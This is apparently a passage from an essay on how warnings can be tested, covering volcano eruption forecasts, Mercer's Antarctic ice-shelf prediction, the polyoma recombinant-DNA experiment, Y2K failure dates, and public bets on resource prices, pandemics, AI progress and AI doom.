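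Giuseppe De Natale, a former director of the observatory, is more worried. Speaking for himself after the July earthquake, he argued that pressure under the volcano has been building since 1950 and that the risk of an eruption is growing with it (Limoncelli, 2026, *Campi Flegrei, esperto avverte*). He may well be right, and his call for urgent work in the area makes sense for the earthquakes alone. But without a rate or a date, his claim that the risk is growing is compatible with both an eruption next month and another century of swelling.

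The yellow level doesn't specify an eruption rate or date either, so 14 years without an eruption show only that unrest at Campi Flegrei can last a long time, which people already knew from the 1980s.

### Why anyone can keep score

Volcano alerts have a mediocre track record, but few other kinds of warning have one at all. One reason is that there are many eruptions to check the alerts against. Kīlauea in Hawaii is the extreme case. Its current eruption began in December 2024 and comes in bursts of high lava fountains, which Johanson (2026), in *Volcano Watch*, described as arriving almost weekly at one stage. In late July 2026 the local observatory was forecasting the 52nd burst and pushed back the expected dates after the summit sank for three days, according to Big Island Video News' *Kīlauea Volcano Update for Monday, July 27* (2026). Forecasters there soon find out when they are wrong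 and can try again on the next burst.

Similar scales also help. Winson and colleagues could combine eruptions from 11 countries in one table because every country had dated, ordered levels, even though some number them upwards and others downwards.

The third reason is that scientists are expected to lower the level when the unrest dies down. This closes the alert, so people can count it as a false alarm if no eruption has come. The Pinatubo scale set minimum waiting times before a reduction, because a volcano can fall quiet shortly before it erupts. A person who issues a general warning has no duty to withdraw it and can leave it in force indefinitely.

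### Axial Seamount: a forecast and its revisions

Axial Seamount is an underwater volcano about 480 km off the coast of Oregon. It endangers nobody, so scientists can publish eruption forecasts without causing alarm or evacuations. It erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. Each time, the seafloor sank abruptly and then slowly rose again as magma returned. William Chadwick of Oregon State University and his colleagues thought the next eruption would come when the seafloor had risen to roughly its previous peak.

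The idea worked in 2015, when an eruption came about seven months after the team forecast it, within the one-year window they had given. The three eruptions came 13 and four years apart, so a random one-year window would have had about a one in eight chance of containing one. The success therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 8 at most, which is good evidence for the method but far from proof.

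After that the swelling slowed. By 2022 the seafloor had regained 92% of the height it lost in 2015, and Chadwick, Nooner and colleagues thought the next eruption was probably still years away (*Inflation at Axial Seamount since its 2015 eruption*, 2022). The team's best guess was that the eruption would come within a year of the swelling reaching the 2015 level (NOAA, *Inflation Threshold Forecasts*). In 2024 the rates of swelling and earthquakes increased, and the researchers forecast an eruption before the end of 2025.

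The pace dropped again in 2025. In the autumn the team moved the forecast to mid-to-late 2026, as Live Science's *Underwater volcano off Oregon coast likely won't erupt until mid-to-late 2026* (2025) reported. By the end of the year the seafloor had passed its 2015 height, but the volcano had not erupted. "In retrospect, we got lucky in 2015," Chadwick said in Science News' *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn’t erupt in 2025 after all*. In slides giving the end of 2026 as the new date, Chadwick (2026) admitted to "moving the goal posts again".

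The team has also raised the threshold. Oregon State University's *Inflation Threshold Forecasts* now projects when the seafloor will reach 30 cm above the 2015 height, instead of 20 cm, and calls the new level "arbitrary". The researchers announce each change and leave the old forecasts up, so readers can see what happened. But they changed the threshold after the seafloor had passed the old one, which means the original idea failed its test and the new version is still unproven.

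Chadwick now also looks at earthquakes, and hypothesizes that the volcano must reach 500 a day before it erupts. Before the 2015 eruption, there were far more earthquakes than there have been recently, and the seafloor was rising by about 70 cm a year, compared with 15 to 25 cm recently. An eruption at a much lower earthquake rate would clearly count against the hypothesis, so this is a good disconfirmation criterion, although the hypothesis is based on a single earlier eruption.

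Axial had still not erupted in early November 2026, which left less than two months for the latest forecast to come true.

A second group, which includes Chadwick, is running a stricter test. In *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025) fit the swelling and earthquake data with a curve that accelerates towards a moment of failure, with ripples that come faster as that moment approaches. The curve has seven adjustable numbers, including the date of failure. When the data are not accelerating in the right way, the model gives no usable date. Lei and Sornette had previously fitted it to 109 landslides, eruptions and similar events, but always after the event, when a flexible curve is much easier to fit.

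About once a month, the group writes a forecast and keeps it secret. It publishes only a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula computes from the file. Nobody can work out the forecast from the hash, but changing one character of the file would produce a different hash. After the next eruption, the group will release every forecast, and anyone will be able to check that the files haven't changed. People who are afraid that a warning would cause panic could use the same method to record a prediction, though it can't warn anyone while it is secret.

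The seal prevents the researchers from rewriting or dropping failed forecasts, but it doesn't define failure. They plan to decide what counts as a successful forecast after they open the files, when they will know which criteria would make their forecasts look successful. They may also adjust the model along the way, and if the forecasts prove wrong, they promise only to publish them "at a later date". They could settle the criteria and the timing now by publishing a scoring rule and a final opening date. By 10 November 2026 they had sealed 12 forecasts, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of the predicted dates have already passed.

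## Historical warnings that named their own tests

Volcanologists can count their successes and failures because volcanoes erupt often. A warning about a new technology or a changing climate usually concerns something that has never happened, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In the three cases below, somebody named a sign that should appear before the disaster, or set up an experiment to look for one. These cases stand out because each has a well-documented test, so they cannot show how often people who give warnings name a test, or how often the result supports them. Starting with the biologist Paul Ehrlich's failed forecasts of mass famine would give quite a different impression.

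### Mercer's ice shelves

In January 1978 John Mercer, a glaciologist at Ohio State University, argued in *Nature* that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by about 5 metres. Much of the sheet rests on rock below sea level, in places 2,500 metres down. Mercer thought it could survive only while ice shelves, the floating platforms at its edges, held it in place. If warmer air and water destroyed the shelves, the ice behind them would thin and retreat. Thomas, Sanderson and Rose (1979), in *Effect of climatic warming on the West Antarctic ice sheet*, agreed that weakening the shelves would eventually cause most of the sheet to collapse.

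Mercer estimated that the two largest shelves, the Ross and the Filchner-Ronne, would be close to retreating once summers there warmed by about 5°C. The best climate model of the time projected more than 10°C of warming at that latitude if carbon dioxide doubled. He expected carbon dioxide to double in about 50 years if fuel use kept growing at its recent rate, or in about 200 years if fuel use stayed level.

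Mercer looked for an earlier sign on the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends north towards South America and is warmer than the rest of the continent. Its ice shelves ended close to the line where the average January temperature is 0°C. He wrote that one warning sign of a dangerous warming trend would be the break-up of ice shelves on both coasts of the peninsula, starting with the northernmost and moving gradually south. He named four shelves just south of the line (Prince Gustav Channel, George VI Sound, Wilkins Sound and Wordie) and asked for regular satellite monitoring.

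The shelves have since retreated or collapsed in roughly the order Mercer gave, although Wordie broke up before Prince Gustav, which is further north. Most of Wordie was lost in the late 1980s. Prince Gustav and the northernmost part of the Larsen shelf, on the same coast, collapsed in 1995. The next part of Larsen to the south collapsed in 2002, over about a month. Wilkins lost large areas in 2008 and 2009, while George VI has retreated but is still mostly there. Some of the breakup happened before Mercer made his prediction, since he reported that about a quarter of Wordie had broken away between 1966 and 1974.

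These collapses are strong evidence of a warming trend in that part of Antarctica, as Mercer said they would be. They are weaker evidence that the West Antarctic ice sheet will collapse. Seabed sediment shows that the Prince Gustav shelf also disappeared for a few thousand years after a natural warming about 5,000 years ago, and the ice sheet survived. Surface meltwater helped to split the peninsula's shelves, whereas West Antarctica is losing most of its ice around the Amundsen Sea, where warm deep water melts the shelves from below. The two large shelves where Mercer expected the ice sheet's collapse to start are still largely intact.

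The collapses tested one step in his argument. After the 2002 collapse, the glaciers that had fed the lost part of Larsen flowed several times faster, as expected if the shelf had been holding them back.

Newspapers have tended to treat the sign and the disaster as the same thing. In 2014, researchers reported that glaciers on the Amundsen Sea had probably begun an irreversible retreat. Business Insider's *An Alarming Prediction About Antarctica Made In 1978 Is Coming True* quoted the New York Times, which said the finding appeared to fulfil Mercer's prediction and recalled that other scientists had attacked his views when he made it. The finding supports his main warning, but it came from different glaciers, not from the sign he had named. *West Antarctic ice sheet and CO2 greenhouse effect* (Benn and Sugden, 2021) revisited the warning and found that much of the later research was consistent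 with it.

As a second test, Mercer proposed checking whether the West Antarctic ice sheet was missing about 125,000 years ago, when the world was slightly warmer. He wrote that its absence then would strengthen his hypothesis. The evidence is still mixed. The genes of Antarctic octopuses suggest that populations now separated by the ice sheet once interbred, which would require open water, but an ice core from near the Ronne shelf suggests that the shelf survived.

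Mercer never said what would make him less worried. One obvious criterion was an ice shelf lasting for decades on the warm side of his temperature line, which would have counted against his theory. He died in 1987, before most of the collapses, so nobody can know how much they would have changed his mind.

### Polyoma virus in bacteria

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists worldwide to postpone some of these experiments, including any that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Some tumour viruses were obvious candidates for study. The usual host, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry a tumour virus's genes into people. The committee acknowledged that it was judging a potential risk with few experimental data.

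In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the conference statement, reports that they were particularly concerned with whether to end the pause in recombinant DNA research. They decided that most of the work could resume with precautions. Scientists drafting safety rules at about this time also listed questions they needed data to answer, such as whether the DNA was active when injected into animals and whether bacteria in the gut would pass it on. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued strict guidelines in 1976.

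Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then led an experiment to test whether the feared route of infection existed. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus that can cause tumours in rodents, because mice catch it easily and a blood test for antibodies reveals even a slight infection. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory, the team put the virus's complete DNA into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. They also injected the combined DNA on its own and inside phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

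A negative result would have meant little if polyoma DNA could not infect mice at all. A companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), tested whether it could. Plain viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus at infecting mice, but injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was typically enough. Mice that ate micrograms of it did not become infected. Injection was therefore the more sensitive test. Feeding was more realistic because the fear was that living bacteria would carry the DNA to places it could not reach by itself.

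No mice became infected from live bacteria that carried the viral DNA on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Some mice became infected after injections of phages, or phage DNA, containing two copies of the viral DNA end to end, from which a mouse cell can recover one complete copy. The phages and their DNA were still far less infectious than the virus itself, and Rowe and Martin's team found the results reassuring. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disagreed in *Nature* later in 1979, arguing that the experiments had not assessed all the risks and that the infections deserved more attention.

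Both sides had a point. If *E. coli* could easily pass a tumour virus to an animal, this experiment would very probably have shown it, so the negative results should have made that danger seem much less likely. The results had almost no bearing on other fears, such as a gut bacterium that produces a toxin or a hormone. Rosenberg and Simon could object to the interpretation partly because nobody had decided beforehand how much an infection from an injected phage would matter.

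The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the start of 1979 and again in 1980, when it moved most work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* to the lowest level of containment. It had proposed the first change in July 1978, before the main polyoma papers came out in March 1979, so their publication can't have prompted it. The results are a more plausible reason for the second change.

Some of the people who had raised the alarm changed their minds before the polyoma results. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was attacking the restrictions by 1977. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had been among the most worried in 1974. He spent much of the next two years breeding a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and learned how poorly even the ordinary laboratory strain did in the gut. In April 1977 he wrote to the director of the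 NIH that he no longer thought experiments with these strains endangered the public. The evidence that changed his mind came up in the course of his work, not from a test he had named in advance.

### The 1999 dates for Year 2000 failures

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits and might read "00" as 1900. Programs that handled future dates could fail before 1 January 2000, when most people expected any trouble. In April 1998 Jo Anne Slaven explained in an online discussion group that accounting software needs the last day of a financial year when the year begins. For a year starting on 1 April 1999, that day was in March 2000. According to Shay (2007), in *Jo Anne [in] Effect [yo]*, others named this the "Jo Anne Effect" and spent months speculating about it. They expected these failures to frighten the public into bank runs and hoarding, though not to be disastrous in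 themselves.

Several Y2K warnings included dates. Harris Miller, head of a computer industry association, told Congress in May 1998 that he was "very confident" some critical government systems would fail, perhaps as early as 1 January 1999 (quoted in Atlee, *Is this Y2K problem for real?*). In *Y2K scenario* (1998), the newsletter writer Gary North predicted that the world economy would begin to implode in 1999 and that bank runs that year were inevitable.

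The research firm Gartner made the most precise forecast. In Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (April 1999), it predicted a rash of errors starting in July and more in October, with 25% of all Year 2000 errors occurring before the end of 1999. But it gave no total, so the percentage was hard to check and would have been consistent with either a catastrophe or a nuisance.

The dates passed with little trouble. The Los Angeles Times' *Early Test of Y2K Bug Gets Passing Grade* (1999) reports that the governments of Canada, Japan and New York State began their financial years on 1 April with almost no problems. Another 46 states did the same on 1 July. Pew Charitable Trusts' *First Y2K Doomsday Passes With Whimper Instead of Bang* (1999) reports only one mishap, in Nebraska, where technicians upgrading a database erased about 2,500 arrest warrants and then recovered them from backups. There was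 no serious trouble on 9 September, when some programs might have mistaken 9/9/99 for an instruction to stop, or on 1 October, when the federal financial year began.

Small failures were common, however. ESJ's *62% of Major Firms Doubt Full Year 2000 Compliance* (1999) reported a survey of 161 large American companies and government agencies, in which 75% had already had a date-related failure but only 2% had suffered a disruption to their business. Someone who had predicted "failures" could cite the first figure, and a sceptic the second. The 75% was only slightly above the previous quarter's 72%, even though many financial years had begun in July. But the survey counted organisations, not errors, so it can't settle whether the rash of errors Gartner predicted occurred.

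Officials could also credit the repairs, on which the states had spent $3.3 billion. All year, Ohio had been running duplicate systems with their clocks set forward, so it already knew that its changes worked, and its quiet July was no surprise. Before 9 September, Gartner's Andy Kyte said in Tech Monitor's *String of nines may disrupt COBOL systems tomorrow* (1999) that the day would not cause many failures, and he worried that people would relax as a result. Because he had said this beforehand, he could fairly treat the quiet day as no evidence about January.

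### Who revised the forecast

Some prominent pessimists had changed their minds before the April date. In March, the Los Angeles Times' *Awareness Is Helping Cool the Y2K Fever* (1999) reported that Peter de Jager, the consultant who had written "Doomsday 2000" six years earlier, had just published "Doomsday Avoided". Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities, had cut his probability of a long global recession from 70% to 45%. Both men cited progress on repairs. For Yardeni's two figures to be consistent, what he had learned must have been nearly three times as likely if no such recession was coming as if one was.

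Another firm, Giga, had warned that the computer chips inside industrial and hospital equipment might be the worst part of the problem. It withdrew the warning in January 1999 because only about 3% of chips turned out to have even minor faults. Giga was responding to direct evidence about the hazard, and the repairs couldn't account for the low fault rate.

Edward Yourdon, a respected writer on software who had moved from New York to New Mexico because of the danger, told the same newspaper that he had grown more pessimistic. In late May, after the April date had passed, he wrote in an essay that his outlook was "essentially unchanged" (reproduced in Atlee, 1999, *Ed Yourdon's "Sayonara" Gives Me Pause*). Yourdon argued from the record of earlier software projects, of which a quarter were cancelled and 15% finished late. He thought small businesses, small towns and poor countries were too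 far behind to have much chance of repairing their systems in time. He also promised that if he was wrong, he would admit it in January.

Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who had expected minor disruption, notes that Yourdon softened his position in October. On New Year's Day Yourdon was "less worried" but thought it was too early to judge. His *Jan 1, 2000 Assessment of the Y2K Situation* (2000) listed further dates to watch, from the first payroll run on 7 January to the end of the quarter in March. Soon afterwards he kept his promise, writing "I was wrong about Y2K" in an essay quoted in *Y2K Worrywarts Look Back* (2000). But he maintained that he had judged the size of the problem correctly and had only underestimated how much of it people would repair. North gave a similar explanation in *On This Day Pre-Y2K* (2000), comparing the programmers to men with bulldozers who had saved a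 cracking dam.

Repairs certainly prevented some failures, but Yourdon's own evidence suggests that he also overestimated the danger. The places he had expected to miss the deadline were the closest thing to a control group, and he acknowledged on 1 January that the lights had stayed on almost everywhere. He also cited inspectors who typically found 100 to 1,000 remaining date errors in every million lines of repaired code, and judged 30% to 40% of them moderate or serious. If so many errors survived the repairs and so little went wrong, most of them must have been less harmful than he thought.

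### How complete the commitments were

| | Mercer | Polyoma experiment | Gartner's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observation** | Ice shelves break up from north to south, four of them named | Mice become infected | A rash of errors, with a quarter of the total before 2000 |
| **Date** | None | The end of the experiment | July and October 1999 |
| **Judge** | Nobody named, but satellite images would show it | The researchers, using a blood test | None |
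| **Credence beforehand** | None | None | None |
| **Credence after each result** | None | None | None |

Without stated probabilities, forecasters could easily leave their beliefs unchanged when the results came in. Yourdon could let April and July pass without contradicting anything he had written, just as US officials in 1976 could keep preparing for swine flu through a summer without outbreaks. Yardeni, unusually, gave a probability both before and after he changed his mind, but he hadn't said in advance what would change it.

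For polyoma and the Year 2000 problem, the most informative tests were ones that people could run themselves. Rowe and Martin did not have to wait for a laboratory accident, and Giga could learn before January 2000 that most chips were harmless. Mercer could not run such a test, because nobody can warm an ice shelf to see whether the glaciers behind it speed up. That evidence came 24 years after his warning, from the Larsen collapse.

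## Public bets on catastrophe and progress

Mercer never said how likely he thought the West Antarctic ice sheet was to collapse. A bet puts some pressure on a person giving a warning to reveal their estimate, because the odds they accept limit how high or low it can be. The two sides also have to agree on a measure, a date and a judge before either can collect.

### Why opponents write better terms

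In August 2026, over two days of public posts, five people agreed on a bet about economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms. US output per person normally grows by about 2% a year after inflation. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will grow by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't.

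Most of the detail came from the two sides looking for loopholes, which someone writing a warning alone has little reason to do. Output can jump after a deep recession, as it did after Covid, so the terms compare each quarter with the highest level reached at least a year earlier. If official statistics count AI systems as part of the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate.

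The terms still have gaps. The bettors haven't chosen the arbiter who would settle a dispute, and they risk only their reputations if they don't pay. A boom from any source would also count, because the terms don't require AI to be the cause.

### What the odds say about belief

Someone who stakes *S* to win *W* expects to gain if their credence is above *S* / (*S* + *W*). For MacAskill's side, the threshold is 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%. The bet therefore suggests that MacAskill's credence is above 20% and Moll's is below it, but not how far above or below. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one person staked $5,000 against another's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. The threshold there was 16.7%, so someone who put the chance of a crash at 20% could have taken the crash side as readily as someone who put it at 90%. The bettors defined a crash by revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic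 and the chip maker Nvidia, and with less than a month left there is no sign of one.

Risk aversion raises the credence a person needs before betting. In a common economic model, every doubling of someone's wealth is worth the same to them. Under this model, a person who stakes a quarter of their wealth at MacAskill's odds needs a credence of 29%, and one who stakes half needs 39%. Accepting a large bet is therefore stronger evidence of belief than the odds alone suggest, while refusing one is weak evidence of doubt.

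The value of money can also depend on the outcome. If an extra dollar would be worth half as much to MacAskill in a world of explosive growth, he would need a credence of 33%. But Moll has agreed to pay any winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, and MacAskill may think such a charity would need the money more in that world, so a credence below 20% could be enough.

The limit is much weaker when stakes are small. If the attention is worth $50 to a bettor, a $100 stake at the same odds is worthwhile at any credence above 10%. For a $10,000 stake, the threshold falls only from 20% to 19.9%.

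### Simon and Ehrlich

The best-known bet of this kind began in 1980, when the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, challenged pessimists to bet on the price of raw materials. Paul Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. According to The San Diego Union-Tribune, they chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and calculated how much of each metal $200 would buy at 1980 prices. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay if they cost less.

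All five metals became cheaper. The basket that had cost $1,000 was now worth $423.93 in 1980 money, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Because the payment depended on the size of the price change, the terms don't directly show how likely either side thought a rise or fall was. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, while Simon's possible loss had no limit, so Ehrlich could reasonably have accepted the bet even if he thought prices were more likely to fall than rise, provided he thought a very large rise was possible.

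Simon also had good timing, since metal prices were high in 1980 after the commodity boom of the 1970s. In 2010 Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski ran the same bet over every ten-year period in about a century of prices and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than Simon. The economist Robin Hanson's claim, reproduced in *Paul Ehrlich*, that almost anyone making Simon's bet in the previous two centuries would have won therefore seems to be wrong for ten-year bets. Economists have kept returning to the question of luck. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) examined it using the methods of finance.

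Long-run data support Simon's position more strongly than the bet does. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon/Ehrlich Bet* (2025) quotes an analysis that found the prices of the five metals had barely changed since 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year.

### Did metal prices test the warning?

Ehrlich said the bet meant nothing. Meadows reports that Ehrlich compared Simon to a man who has jumped off the Empire State Building and, passing the tenth floor, says that things are going well so far. This is the familiar reply that the disaster is still to come, and it would have been more convincing if Ehrlich had made it in 1980, when he chose the metals himself.

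The result should have somewhat lowered Ehrlich's confidence in his theory of scarcity. Suppose the theory gave the basket an 80% chance of becoming more expensive, and someone who rejected it would have said 50%. The fall in price was then 2.5 times as probable if the theory was wrong, which is enough to lower a 50% credence in the theory to 29%. But the bet tested only one part of his outlook. He was best known for predicting famine, which was what had frightened people, and the price of tungsten has very little to do with whether people can grow enough food.

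In the 1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet, with $1,000 on each of a list of trends over the following decade. The list began with higher global temperatures and more carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and low-level ozone in the air (Econlib, 2008). Simon refused. According to *Truth Serum*, he objected that government policy could affect the results, and he expected some kinds of pollution to rise while countries industrialised and fall once they were rich. He offered to bet on direct measures of human welfare instead, but the two sides never agreed.

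*Truth Serum* argues that Ehrlich and Schneider chose trends that Simon should have expected to lose on even if he was right about the world. The criticism is fair for most of the trends listed above. Carbon dioxide, for example, was going to increase whoever was right, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. The two sides largely agreed about where such measurements were heading but disagreed about whether people would be worse off as a result, so a bet on welfare would have been the better test.

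### Rees, Pinker and the missing judge

In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterror or "bioerror", meaning an accident with a pathogen, would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. They registered the bet with Long Bets, a website that records public predictions. The stake was $400, which UnHerd called "relatively piddling", so it is weak evidence of how confident either man was.

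Covid-19 then put far more than a million people in hospital within six months. The bet's terms specified which health agencies' figures would count, but not who would decide whether the pandemic had started with an accident. Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker if it had spread naturally from animals. The bet was still unsettled in June 2021, when Rees returned to the subject in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021).

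Their bet needed a default outcome. They could have agreed, for instance, that Pinker would win unless a named body blamed an accident by a certain date, or that they would split the money according to a named panel's estimate of the probability of an accident.

Other people have bet on the origin of Covid and agreed to let someone's opinion settle the bet. Peter Miller staked $100,000, a large part of his wealth, on a debate before two judges in which he argued that the virus had a natural origin. According to *Peter Miller*, he thought each judge had a 20% chance of deciding against him, so he put his risk of a disastrous loss at 4% if their votes were independent. The votes probably weren't independent, because both judges would hear the same arguments.

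The blogger Scott Alexander made a larger bet that polls of superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, would not shift within two years to favour a laboratory leak. They did not, and in August 2026 he announced in *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000. He admitted that he had been betting at least as much on how rarely decisive evidence turns up four to six years after an event, and how rarely people change their minds without it. The odds therefore partly reflected his opinion of forecasters, not just his credence in a natural origin.

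### Betting on the end of the world

A person who bets that humanity will die out can't collect after winning, so the doubter can pay first and let them use the money in the meantime. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The economist Bryan Caplan, known for never having lost a public bet, bet against him by giving him $100 up front (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

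The terms count the world as surviving if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, so Caplan would win even if an AI disaster killed nearly everyone.

Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year above inflation, so Caplan saw this mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. Yudkowsky's side depends on how he would value later money if he were certain the world would survive. Suppose he would then discount it by a rate *d* each year for *t* years. Taking the money now is worthwhile if his credence in the end of the world is above:

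1 − (1 + *d*)^*t* / 2

| Yearly discount rate, after inflation | Credence needed over 13 years | Credence needed over 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

The last column fits a newer bet, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026). Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500 plus inflation on the same date. These terms are much better for Caplan than those of the earlier bet because he has to wait less than four years.

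These figures are only a rough guide. In a comment on the first bet, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. However sure they are of disaster, a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at less than 5.5% above inflation would do better to take the bank loan than Caplan's 2017 terms. The 2026 terms amount to at least 19% a year. In a discussion of an earlier bet, Colbourn had written that he could borrow at about 10% against his cryptocurrency holdings, though the rate might rise. If he still could, the money alone was a poor reason to bet with Caplan, and he may have wanted the publicity.

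That earlier bet, for €10,000, runs to the end of 2027. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in 10 million. Colbourn thought AGI was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom. Their estimates were so far apart that almost any terms in between would look good to both.

Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan, the most famous doomsday bet, is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, because he said it did not necessarily represent a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

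Caplan also argues that people who expect AI to kill everyone would be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be. The argument is weaker than it seems, because borrowing can be a bad deal even for someone who takes the risk seriously. Someone who sees a 30% chance of doom within four years and borrows at 10% above inflation should expect to repay about $1.02 in real terms for every dollar borrowed. At 60%, borrowing makes sense on average but leaves a 40% chance of being alive and deep in debt.

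### The mathematics olympiad

Bets on AI progress avoid these problems because both sides expect to be around for the result. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long disagreed about how suddenly AI would become powerful. In late 2021 they struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on that would resolve soon. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano's view made it more likely than his own did that the world economy would double over some four-year period before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but saw no good way for Yudkowsky to win until the end was close.

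Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious mathematics contest for school pupils, as the subject of their bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

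Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. Christiano proposed "epistemic credit", measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or 1 bit, because he gave the event a 16% probability and Christiano gave it 8%. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano first suggested that an AI win should double the weight people gave to Yudkowsky's views relative to his own. After a reader called that far too strong, he agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought about the question for long.

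Christiano also said in advance how the outcome might change his views, which people rarely do when they bet. A gold medal might raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and in a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change implies a likelihood ratio of 2. It also implies that four years without a gold medal should have lowered his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 23.7%, although he did not give that figure.

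In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six IMO problems. Both scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to "yes" after Christiano confirmed the result. But neither model solved the hardest problem, which he had given AI a 4% chance of solving. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) points out that his doubts had largely been about that problem.

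Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was also a poor measure of progress that year because, by bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. A year later, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a Chinese company's model had earned full marks. Yudkowsky's higher probability was the better forecast, and one contest after Christiano's deadline, AI completed the task he had thought hardest.

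### Marcus, Brundage and offers against fast progress

In December 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Some are tasks ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Others include writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Judges chosen by both men will decide the outcome.

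Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, so he should have been at least 91% confident of winning. Marcus only needed to be less than 91% confident that Brundage would win, and the terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both men have promised to give their full stake to charity whatever happens, so the loser only gives up the choice of charity. This makes losing much less painful, though the odds are still ten to one.

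In a passage reproduced in *Miles Brundage*, Scott Alexander complained that the terms were too favorable to Marcus. If AI made a Nobel-quality discovery but narrowly failed to write a great book, Marcus could claim victory over the optimists, even though he had often described modern AI as mostly hype. In January 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

The bet has a year left. The tasks involving mathematics and code look much more attainable now than they did when the two men agreed on the list. The book and the screenplay are harder to predict because they depend on the judges' taste. Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win.

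In 2022 two sceptics, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, made an open offer to bet at even odds that no more than one of several AI milestones would occur by the start of 2026. The milestones included an AI scoring above 80% on every subject of a broad knowledge test and a training run costing $1 billion, according to the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Traders on that market at one point gave the two men an 8% chance of winning. A second part of the offer runs to the end of 2029.

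Anyone who offers to bet against rapid AI progress today should expect well-informed takers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. In late 2025, Grilo was still offering to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

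### Capability is not harm

Winning a bet about what AI can do doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Two people might both give a 25% chance to transformative AI by 2040, but one thinks it would be 10% likely to cause a catastrophe and the other 90%. Their estimates of the overall risk are then 2.5% and 22.5%. If a result like the gold medal moves them both from 25% to 40%, those estimates rise to 4% and 36%, and the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 32.

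In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan, who is also the judge, agreed to pay $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy by 2044. The bet deliberately covers changes for better or worse. Karnofsky suspects such a change will happen, but is undecided about whether it will be good or bad.

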